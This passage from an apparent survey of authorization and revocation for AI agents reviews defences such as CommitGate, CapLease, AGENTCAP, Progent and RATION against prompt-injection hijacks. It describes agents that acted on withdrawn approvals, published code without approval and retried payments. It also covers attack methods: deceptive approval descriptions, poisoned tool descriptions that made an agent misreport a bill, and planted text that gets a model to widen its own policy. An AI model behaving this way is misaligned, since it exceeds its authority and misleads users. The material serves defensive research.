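Standard tests can miss when an agent acts on an approval that has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four models went ahead in all 12 runs. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only whether the database ends up in the right state.

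### Publishing code after the approval is withdrawn

The most realistic test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix a historical bug in the popular Python library Requests, run the tests, and publish the result to a production repository. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew the approval to publish after the agent had read it. Its instructions were to use a staging repository, which had its own approval, if it lost access to production.

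GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four attempts per condition. When the release service checked only that the repository was unchanged, it accepted all 12 unapproved publications. The code passed the tests every time, so nothing about it would have alerted anyone. With CommitGate, the service accepted none of the 12 unapproved publications, but accepted all 12 in runs where the approval still stood. After a refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. The two smaller models rarely reached the point of publishing, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

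CommitGate's extra check is fast. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical decision, compared with a simpler authorization check given the same evidence. A complete operation took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average.

Like PORTICO, CommitGate enforces only what its policy contains. If nobody lists the account on file as a premise, a change to that account won't stop the payment. CommitGate also does not check effects that bypass the protected service.

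### When one company approves and another pays

The bank can't easily check the user's approval at the commit point if another company's system stores that approval. CommitGate handles this with a reservation, which is a single-use, short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one exact effect. The bank uses up the reservation in the same step as the payment.

The drawback is that withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. If the reservation lasts for a time τ, and each company's clock is within ε of a common time, the payment can happen up to

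τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. A shorter τ reduces the risk but causes more legitimate payments to fail. In a test with 16 programs writing to separate records across two machines, about 97% of writes finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and all of them finished within a second. A user who realizes that an invoice is fake will usually take much longer than that to react, so a one-second reservation adds little risk.

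When the 16 programs all tried to change the same record, exactly one succeeded in each round, even with more time. Its write created a new version of the record, which made the other 15 reservations out of date.

### What the user thinks they approved

An approval protects the user only if the description they saw was accurate. In many coding tools, the agent writes that description, so a hijacked agent can describe a malicious command as a harmless settings change. Security researchers call this attack "Lies-in-the-Loop".

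*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that a program outside the agent should write the description shown for approval, based on the actual command. The program also stores a hash of the command with the approval and refuses to run anything with a different hash. In three tests, the agent swapped the command after approval, and the prototype refused to run it each time. Weng treats these tests as a demonstration that the code works. The prototype relies on every action going through the program and on the agent being unable to tamper with the approval screen, but it doesn't enforce either condition.

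Comparing hashes is easy, but describing what a command will do is much harder. Weng ran the prototype on 1,330 known ways of misusing ordinary Unix programs, and it let 10% through without a warning. It also labelled 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, mostly because they used programs that weren't on its list of trusted tools. With a longer list, the prototype would give fewer pointless warnings but miss more attacks. This is much less of a problem for bank payments.

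A command can make changes the user didn't approve even when it runs exactly as approved. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) describes a developer who approves a command that saves changes to a project's history. The project has a hook, a script that runs automatically before each save and adds every modified file. In 9 of 20 runs with Claude Code, the saved version included an edit that the approval didn't cover, although there was no attacker. Wang's proposed token, which records the tool, its arguments, the session and an expiry time, made no significant difference because the agent ran exactly the approved command.

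*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for cases where a tool call stays the same after approval but its effect changes. For example, the user might approve a message to "the accountant", and the address book entry might change before the agent sends it. The paper's system, EffectGuard, does a trial run of risky actions so that the approval can cover the effect. In this example, the user would approve the actual address the message would go to.

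### Two agents, one purchase

An agent can also exceed a limit even when no single permission is too broad. Zhou and Zhang consider a user who wants one item. The main agent starts two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user receives two items. The parent-child delegation rule doesn't prevent this because it limits each child separately.

The agents therefore need a shared record of what remains. Let B be the limit for the task, S the amount spent and R the amount reserved for operations in progress. An agent may reserve a further amount x only if

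S + R + x ≤ B.

The software has to check this condition and add x to R in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could see that one item remained and reserve it before either had updated the record.

For the March invoice, B is 1,200 euros. If two sub-agents try to pay it, the software allows the first to reserve the money and refuses the other.

### Retries that pay twice

A single agent can cause the same problem by repeating a request. If the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost, the agent can't distinguish this from a failed payment and may try again.

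Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from making the same payment twice. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that the bank will reject the used token, but the agent can request a new one for the same payment. The token system records two tokens, each used once, and the supplier receives the money twice.

Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 10,152 simulated cases in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of cases. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Every case included such a fault, so the rates measure how agents react to uncertainty, not how often ordinary tasks end in double payments.

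Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the user's decision instead of uses of a token. For the March invoice it would work like this:

1. **Issue.** The user confirms the payment. CapLease stores the exact action together with that confirmation and a budget of one use. If the agent requests the same payment again under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record and doesn't create a new permission.
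2. **Prepare.** Before anything goes to the bank, CapLease marks the use as taken, in one indivisible step. It also computes an idempotency key, like the one ScopeGate requires, from the record, the use and the tool. This operation identifier stays the same however often the agent retries.
3. **Commit.** The bank pays and returns a receipt with the same identifier, and CapLease marks the operation as complete.

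If the receipt doesn't arrive, the record stays at the second step. A retry sends the same identifier, so the bank returns the earlier result without paying again. With b as the number of uses the user confirmed, the design guarantees that

effects ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

The first inequality holds only if the bank detects repeated identifiers. CapLease can ensure it starts at most b operations, but it can't stop a bank that ignores identifiers from carrying out one of them twice. Using a service that detects repeats, Xu and colleagues found no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the software at awkward moments.

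An ordinary database on a server gave the same protection when it followed the same steps. The improvement comes from keeping a lasting record of each decision, so a company could add this record without adopting a new kind of token. Progent blocked 89% of the calls that lacked authority in these tests but allowed every repeated call, because its rules check whether a call is permitted, not how often the agent has made it.

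A hijacked agent might claim repeated timeouts to get supplier A paid several times, but CapLease would return the same record and identifier for each request.

### When the agent changes its plan

These safeguards work best when a retry looks like the original call. Programs usually retry that way, but Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might change the arguments, split the purchase into parts or switch to a different tool, so the new call no longer carries the old identifier.

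CapLease converts each call to a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same payment count as one action. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, this reduced the share it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. It wrongly matched none of another 324 pairs, whose calls had different effects.

But two transfers of 600 euros, or a card payment, differ from a single transfer of 1,200 euros, so CapLease would require a new confirmation. The user might give it without realizing that the original transfer could still go through.

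The shared limit can catch these cases if it covers the whole invoice, whatever tool the agent uses to pay. After the timeout, the software doesn't know whether the bank has paid, so it keeps the 1,200 euros reserved. That leaves nothing for a card payment or two smaller transfers. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping such a record until the service reports what happened. Withdrawing the user's approval in the meantime would block a retry but wouldn't cancel an order the bank already has. If the order never reached the bank, supplier A has to wait for its money until the software or a person has checked with the bank.

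## Can authority be withdrawn after a hijack?

Expiry times, use limits and PORTICO's contracts all end a permission on terms set before the task began. Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it would have expired, so it depends on detecting that something is wrong. In the invoice case, the bank might text the user about a payment to an unfamiliar account, or a monitoring program might flag an agent that has suddenly opened 400 messages. Until the hijack is detected, the attacker can use everything the agent's credentials allow. Even then, the withdrawal still has to reach every service that accepts those credentials.

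### How many calls get through

Suppose an attacker hijacks the assistant just after it receives a one-hour token, and the assistant makes 20 calls a minute. The services check the token offline, meaning that they verify its signature and expiry time themselves and never contact the issuer. Somebody notices the hijack after 5 minutes and tells the issuer to revoke the token. The services don't hear about this, so the agent can make

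20 × (60 − 5) = 1,100

more calls. A 30-second token allows at most 10 calls if the issuer refuses to renew it, and a one-use token allows at most one.

| Credential | Calls before anyone notices | Calls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked offline | 100 | 1,100 |
| 30-second tokens, no renewal after the alarm | 100 | At most 10 |
| One-use tokens, one at a time, none issued after the alarm | 100 | At most 1 |

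The middle column is the same in every row because the issuer keeps renewing tokens until someone tells it to stop. Shorter token lifetimes therefore reduce only the harm done after the hijack is detected. Reducing the harm done before then requires faster detection or tighter permissions.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares limiting a credential by time with limiting it by number of calls. If an agent makes v calls per unit of time and its credential lasts for a time T, it can make up to v × T calls after a revocation that doesn't reach any service. If the credential instead allows n calls, the agent can make at most n, however fast it works. After that it needs a new credential, which the issuer refuses to grant.

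In Parakhin's simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step. It made 6,000 unauthorized calls when its credential lasted 60 steps, 500 when the issuer announced the revocation after a 5-step delay, and 50 when the credential allowed only 50 calls. These results follow almost directly from the formulas, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it. The 50-call limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with five credentials could make five times as many calls.

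An agent with a small call budget still needs limits on the payee and the amount, because one payment of 10,000 euros could do more harm than 1,100 searches of the mailbox.

### Switching off a forwarder

Capability systems avoid the problem of informing every service. They can use the forwarder that Miller and colleagues described, which would work like this for the March invoice:

1. The user's software keeps its own reference to the bank and creates a small forwarding program with a switch.
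2. It gives the agent a reference to the forwarder and keeps control of the switch.
3. While the switch is on, the forwarder passes the agent's payment orders to the bank.
4. When the user cancels the task, the software turns the switch off, and further orders go nowhere.

The agent still has its reference, but the reference no longer leads to the bank. Any copies the agent passed to sub-agents lead to the same forwarder, so they stop working too, and nobody has to find them. With a separate forwarder for each sub-agent, the user's software could cut off one and leave the others working.

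Software that keeps the real tokens away from the agent, as MiniScope does, can also withdraw authority by no longer attaching them to calls. Both approaches need a trusted program between the agent and the service, and legitimate work stops if that program fails. Turning off the switch also doesn't affect an order that the forwarder has already passed on.

### Getting the news to every service

Many agents present their tokens directly to services, without a forwarder. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for an application to ask the authorization server to cancel a token. The final draft requires that server to invalidate the token immediately, but the change may take longer to reach other servers. An application may also have a refresh token, which it uses to obtain new access tokens. If the application revokes its refresh token,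 an authorization server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those issued under the same approval.

The application has to know which token to cancel, and Cline got this wrong. The draft *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let a security tool ask the authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. This is safer when nobody knows which token the attacker has, but the user has to sign in again everywhere.

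Neither request reaches a service that checks tokens offline. Such a service could instead check each token with the issuer on every call, which adds a delay. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the delay as acceptable in most cases. It also describes an alternative, a token that lasts about five minutes. A hijacked agent making 20 calls a minute could then make up to 100 calls before its token expired.

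The issuer can also contact the services. The OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, has a Shared Signals Framework for sending security notices between companies. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, uses part of it under the name continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra ID and the applications notify each other directly when something relevant changes. An application can then reject a token even though its signature is valid and it hasn't expired.

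Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, long enough for the hijacked agent in the example to make 300 calls. Because a notice can end a token early, Microsoft also lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). If a notice never arrived, the agent could make 33,600 calls before a fresh 28-hour token expired.

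Microsoft lists five events that trigger a notice: somebody deletes or disables the account, the user's password changes, multi-factor authentication is turned on for the user, an administrator revokes a token, or the user's risk level rises. All five concern the account or its tokens, so a strange payment by the agent doesn't trigger a notice until a person or another program responds to it, for example by asking an administrator to revoke the token.

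### When a notice gets stuck

A service may confirm that it has received a revocation notice without acting on it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with eight gateways, programs that check an agent's calls before passing them to tools. Two receivers each collected revocation notices for four gateways. In the faulty condition, the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

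Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender had every reason to think the permission had been withdrawn. But the four cut-off gateways kept accepting it. In every round, 112 of the 225 calls took effect, compared with none when the connection worked. The proportion doesn't generalize, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways.

Liu and colleagues then let an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini choose its own calls. When the revocation notices worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. With one connection blocked, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases.

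The proposed remedy is a stricter definition of completion. A revocation is complete only when every gateway on a fixed list confirms that it now refuses the permission, and separate checks of the files and databases find no further changes during a set period. This definition doesn't cover gateways missing from the list.

Another approach, described in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), is to give a parent agent's descendants credentials that work only while the parent keeps sending proof that it is active. If the parent stops, the credentials expire after a known interval. A lost message then ends access instead of prolonging it, but a network fault can also interrupt legitimate work.

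### Tokens that the issuer has never seen

Tokens are hardest to revoke when agents can make new ones without the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". If a user withdraws an agent's access after it has passed narrowed macaroons or Biscuits to sub-agents, the issuer has no list of those tokens and no direct way to warn every service that might accept them.

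How hard it is to withdraw authority depends on who checks the tokens. If the bank in the invoice example deletes its secret key K, the macaroon and every narrower version of it stop working, even though the bank has never seen the narrower ones. Biscuits can have many verifiers, and the revocation must reach each one separately.

South recommends using the Shared Signals Framework to spread news of a revocation. Because that news may arrive late, South also recommends credentials with a fixed number of uses, the same limit that Parakhin analyzed. South notes that revoking an agent's current access may leave its registration and trust relationships in place. After a compromise, an organization therefore also has to remove the agent's identity and its entries on access lists, or the attacker may be able to use them again.

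### Triggers that need no person

Software can cut an agent off much faster than a person can. AGENTCAP, the system that issues a token for every tool call, keeps a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each agent. After a normal outcome the score becomes

t + 0.01 × (1 − t),

and after an anomaly it becomes

0.7 × t.

An anomaly is a call that the system refuses, or a completed call that the surrounding software labels as suspicious. Three anomalies in a row reduce a score of 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. In the default configuration, after the second anomaly the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third the system revokes all its permissions and sandboxes it. The example banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single anomaly from that starting score blocks them.

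In the invoice case, AGENTCAP's provenance check already stops the payment to the attacker's account. The refusal lowers the score to 0.56, which helps only against the attacker's next attempts. For example, the white text might also include an instruction to pay supplier A 10,000 euros. The example policy would otherwise allow that payment, but the low score blocks it.

It also blocks the legitimate one. Each normal outcome raises the score by 1% of its remaining distance to 1, so climbing from 0.56 back to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes. An honest agent could get into the same position by trying to pay before checking the balance, because AGENTCAP refuses that too.

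False alarms can outnumber real ones because hijacks are rare. Suppose attackers hijack 10 of 10,000 sessions, and a trigger detects all 10 but also fires in 1% of the others. It raises about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, thresholds and rates of change, and the system sandboxed a misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies. The system approved the legitimate request in every trial, but each trial contained only one such request, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms over a long working day.

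An attacker can also avoid the trigger. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some of the attacks that still succeeded only changed the agent's answer to the user. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy didn't protect, or planted a value in a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. AGENTCAP's rules didn't block such calls. If the surrounding software also classified them as normal, they would raise the agent's score.

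Attackers can also set off the trigger on purpose. Someone who wants to stop a company's payments could plant text that makes an agent attempt three forbidden calls, which would get the agent sandboxed.

### Sparing an agent that two others use

Anyone who revokes a permission has to work out who should lose access. Suppose a company's invoice assistant and tax assistant both delegate to the same document reader, which delegates to a translation agent. If the company cuts the link between the invoice assistant and the document reader, the reader still has valid authority from the tax assistant, which still needs it.

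Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to those it delegates to. Let reach(G) be all the agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point by following arrows in graph G. If somebody revokes link e, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning those in the first set but not in the second. In the example, every agent remains reachable through the tax assistant, so the company removes one link and no agent loses all its authority.

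Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. A tree cascade revokes everything downstream of the link, which would disable the document reader and the translation agent and leave the tax assistant without help. A cascade that stops at the company's boundary would not reach the translation agent if that agent belonged to another company. If the invoice assistant were also the reader's only source of authority, the translation agent would keep a permission that no longer had a valid source.

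The company also has to calculate the effect of several revocations together, not one at a time. Cutting only the invoice assistant's link to the reader, or only the tax assistant's, disconnects no agent. If the company cuts both, the reader and the translation agent are disconnected, but software that calculated each cut separately would find no agents to revoke. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

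Liu and colleagues also replayed delegations recorded from 500 runs of LangGraph workflows. In each of 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA's rule preserved the agent's authority and a tree cascade revoked it. Both results follow from the definitions of the two rules, and the researchers designed the workflows, so the test doesn't show how common shared agents are in practice. VERA's rule also assumes that one valid source is enough, but an agent that needs two approvals should lose access when either is withdrawn.

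After a hijack, though, an agent may need to be restricted even if its authority is still valid. If the document reader opened the PDF with the white text, the attacker may control it too, and it can still use whatever the tax assistant delegated to it. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes temporary restrictions for such cases. A security warning about one agent can limit what the agents above and below it in the affected workflow may do, even though their credentials remain valid. Unrelated workflows continue. The proposal relies on another system to detect the compromise, and the paper supports it with worked examples.

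### Work that continues after "stop"

Revoking a credential prevents new calls, but it may not stop one the agent has already started. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested cancellation in six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In each one, at least one kind of tool could finish its work after the framework reported the run cancelled. Usually, the tool was running on a separate thread, which the framework stopped waiting for but couldn't interrupt. A user who presses "stop" might therefore see a confirmation and later find that a payment still went out.

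Pausing for approval has a similar gap. In the five frameworks that can pause before a tool call, pausing one call didn't stop others in the same step from running. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, and all 577 actions scheduled alongside a pause ran before anybody could reject them.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a reference monitor that blocks further actions from a cancelled run. It stopped every violation in the tests, provided that every action went through it, and it adds about a millisecond to each write.

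Cancellation is even weaker when the work runs on another company's servers. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of common protocols. Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, describes cancellation as an attempt that may fail. These rules are reasonable because a remote service may already have done something it can't undo, but they mean a confirmation doesn't prove the work has stopped.

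*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how work can continue after all the usual steps to stop it. In the invoice case, for example, the hijacked assistant might place an order to pay the attacker at six the next morning. A payment service checks the token, accepts the order and queues it. That evening the user notices and presses "stop". The software confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the token and the assistant's process exits. At six, another program takes the order from the queue and pays the attacker, because the service doesn't check the token again.

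A check at the commit point would stop this payment, provided notice of the withdrawal has reached the service. Zhu and Wang also try to determine whether anything started under the old authority could still take effect anywhere.

### The cut and the fences

Zhu and Wang call a source of authority, such as the user's grant for the invoice task, a root. Each root has a numbered period called an epoch. Their protocol shuts down a root as follows:

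1. **Cut.** A permanent record ends epoch 1 and begins epoch 2. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or extend a permission under epoch 1. The record also fixes a list of the services and the messages in transit that the shutdown must account for.
2. **Fences.** Each service that could produce an effect learns of the cut and starts refusing every request under epoch 1, including requests that were already in a queue.
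3. **Accounting.** Each service reports the work it accepted before its fence went up and what became of it. Every message between services must have one record of being sent and one of how it ended.
4. **Answer.** A verifier combines the reports and decides whether the old authority could still cause anything.

The cut alone wouldn't stop the queued payment, since the assistant created the order beforehand. The fence stops it if the service checks the epoch just before paying. Fences go up at slightly different times. If the cut happens at 18:00:00 and the bank's fence goes up at 18:00:04, a payment the bank irrevocably accepted at 18:00:02 still stands. The bank must issue a receipt for it so that it appears in the final account.

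The records of messages also help prevent an order in transit from being overlooked. A mail service might correctly report that it has nothing left to send just after passing an order to the bank, and the bank might correctly report an empty queue just before the order arrives.

The verifier gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Nothing on the fixed list can still take effect under the old authority | The bank refused the queued order, and every message is accounted for |
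| Not quiescent | Some work is still live, or an effect got past a fence | The order is still waiting, and the bank has no fence |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The payment service doesn't answer |

Waiting never changes either of the last two answers to the first. If a service provides no way to query its work, block it or confirm that it has ended, the answer stays indeterminate, because a service that has dropped the order can look the same from outside as one that will pay it in the morning.

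"Quiescent" applies to only one root, so a shared agent can continue under another root. To do so, it must get a new authorization for exactly the same remaining work, and that authorization can't rely on the old root. Relabelling the work isn't enough, because the attacker could then continue under someone else's authority.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 prepared cases on a local system. The simulated service accepted an action that the agent had scheduled earlier in the two cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. With a cut and a fence, it refused the action in both cases, in one case after a restart, and in another where a program had started before the cut. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separate checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

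This shows that the software follows the protocol in those cases. The actions were harmless entries in a local file and involved no bank, mail provider or other outside service. Real companies may not build fences or report their unfinished work to a common verifier, and without their cooperation the usual answer would be indeterminate.

### What nobody can recall

Zhou and Zhang observe that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has gone. If the agent has only proposed a payment, the software can discard it. If the payment is in a queue, a fence can stop it. Once the bank has paid, revoking the agent's permission has no effect on that payment. The user can ask for the money back, but that is a new transaction that needs its own authorization and may fail.

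Disclosures are worse because no later action can undo them. Once the mailbox's contents reach the attacker's address, the user can warn the customers whose details were in the messages, but the attacker still has those details.

If the attacker used a forwarded password-reset message to get into another account, cancelling all the assistant's tokens does not sign the attacker out of it. The user has to work out which accounts the attacker could have entered using the forwarded mail, and secure each one.

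## Do these defences hold under attack, and what harm remains?

Revoking a permission can't reverse a payment or undo the leak of a mailbox, so an authorization layer has to stop most attacks before they take effect. Researchers test this by adding the layer to an agent and running the kinds of attack they use on unprotected agents. The attack success rate usually falls to a few percent or to zero, but a low rate can also mean that the attacks were weak or that the protected agent could hardly do anything.

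### AGENTCAP on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP, which issues a separate token for each tool call, on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark that tests a single step instead of a whole task. Its attacks either steal data or do direct harm.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with it | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Loss when nobody attacks |
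|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% | 2.0 points |

These reductions are large and the drawbacks modest. But each figure comes from a single run, and both models are older than OpenAI's current ones. None of the attacks was adapted to AGENTCAP. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies themselves, using the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks. They didn't change the policies once testing began, so they couldn't have tuned them to the results. But unlike a company that runs a general assistant, they knew every task the agent would face.

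The zero attack success rates for GPT-5.4 may be partly due to the model as well as AGENTCAP. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or a data field unlabelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for each benchmark domain, not for each model, so the same gaps were presumably there when GPT-5.4 ran, but it never made a harmful call that they would have allowed.

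They also ran Progent, whose rules can change during a task, on the same AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o. It stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with AGENTCAP's 74.88%. GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during each task and often restricted arguments to values it could foresee from the user's request, which blocked legitimate calls. The test therefore compared policies written by a model with AGENTCAP policies written by two researchers who had read the task list.

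### What a zero means

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

None of the 949 attacks succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3%. At that rate, a fraudster who mails the March invoice to 10,000 people would succeed against about 30 of them. ScopeGate refused 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model, which puts its limit at about 10%. ScopeGate is ordinary code and doesn't fail at random, so the 10% reflects how few kinds of call the test covered.

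Some papers print such a limit next to the zero. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), which describes a defence against false notes in an agent's memory, reports no successes in 300 adaptive attacks and an upper limit of 1.3%. (The formula above gives 1.0%. The difference comes from the type of interval.)

The 0.3% limit is too optimistic for AgentDojo, because its 949 cases reuse 97 user tasks. If all the cases that share a task succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would amount to 97 independent trials, and the limit would be about 3%. AGENTCAP also had nothing to stop in most cases, since only about 315 of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 without it. If those 315 are the cases that tested AGENTCAP, up to about 1% of hijacks could still get past it, even with independent trials.

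An attack success rate of zero can also be due to the model rather than the defence. When Narisetty and colleagues attacked a small model in AgentDojo's simulated office, no attack succeeded even without a defence. In one case, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and the model read the planted instructions but ignored them and wrote the summary. A defence tested only on those tasks would have had a success rate of zero against it even if it blocked nothing.

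Sometimes the scoring method makes a result of zero successful attacks almost certain. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to make a chatbot reveal secrets from its standing instructions. A filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of those instructions, and they found no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The formula gives a limit of 0.02%. But the scorer also looked for the secrets as exact strings of text, so a disguised secret could have passed the filter and gone uncounted.

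These limits estimate how often more attacks of the same kind would succeed, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts by looking for a different kind. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks in this way and broke defences whose published attack success rates were near zero.

### Attacks on the policy

An attacker can beat a detector by finding wording that it doesn't recognize. Rewording doesn't work against a layer that checks tool calls with ordinary code, so the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted calls or get the policy changed.

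In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried to change the policy in Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, ran their agent and wrote Progent's rules. They planted text that described the malicious call as a routine, already authorized step, hoping the model would add a rule to allow it. They ran Progent in its default configuration, which permits such additions. The tests used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and the figures are averages over three runs.

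| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which succeeded less often on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent's developers had found similar attack success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. But Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

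This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from one attack template and one small model. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses only permitted calls, but they say they will study this next. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the policy was chosen. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes software that applies the policy while the model generates its output, so the agent can't write a forbidden tool call. When the researchers supplied correct policies, an attacker who knew the defence never succeeded in any of four environments. When a language model selected the policy, the attacker succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios but never in the other three environments. Even with a correct policy, the attacker could influence which of the allowed actions the agent took.

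### RATION and a persistent attacker

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) put much more effort into the attack. RATION, a system from the AI search company Perplexity, uses a model to extract limits from the user's request, such as a recipient or a maximum sum. It takes other rules from records of similar tasks, which show which tools an agent normally uses, how many calls it makes and how much text it processes. Ordinary code blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool outside the normal set. If the agent is only making more calls or processing more text than usual, the code holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

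The main test used DTap, a benchmark with 14 domains and attacks generated by an automated attacker. With GPT-5.4, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack than without it. Du and colleagues ran the adaptive tests only in the telecom domain, where RATION does much better than its average. The two automated attacks in these tests used feedback from up to 200 runs per task.

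| Attack | No defence | RATION | RATION with protected tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap's own attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| One attack written by hand for RATION | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search over many candidates | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

Every successful automated attack on RATION altered a tool description, the text that tells the model what a tool does. In one case, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description, telling the agent to round amounts up to the next ten dollars. The agent looked up the right customer, got the correct amount, $75.89, and told the user $80.00. RATION allowed the lookup because it was legitimate, and it doesn't check what the agent tells the user.

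Du and colleagues assumed that tool descriptions are trustworthy. When they restored the descriptions from a trusted copy and restarted the automated attacks, each of the two succeeded only 1.2% of the time. The assumption is reasonable when a company writes its own tools, but riskier when an agent connects to tool servers run by strangers.

The handwritten attack on RATION did much worse than DTap's own attacks, even though the people who wrote it knew exactly how RATION works. Narisetty and colleagues' handwritten attack on Progent also did poorly. But automated search more than doubled the success rate against RATION, so the 2.6% success rate against Progent probably understates what a persistent attacker could achieve.

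Du and colleagues replayed the attacks they had developed against RATION on other defences, without adapting them. The attacks produced by repeated rewriting succeeded 51.2% of the time against Progent and 47.0% against CaMeL. Many of these attacks may work through tool descriptions or false answers, which neither system is claimed to control.

### Results on harder tasks

A defence can also look good because the benchmark's tasks suit it. Du and colleagues ran several systems on the same three benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo and AgentDyn and GPT-5.4 for DTap. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed under attack.

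| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5%, 58.2% | 53.7%, 55.1% | 38.7%, 65.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2%, 42.8% | 0.2%, 1.1% | 28.4%, 58.3% |
| Progent | 7.1%, 64.3% | 2.2%, 4.1% | 31.1%, 63.4% |
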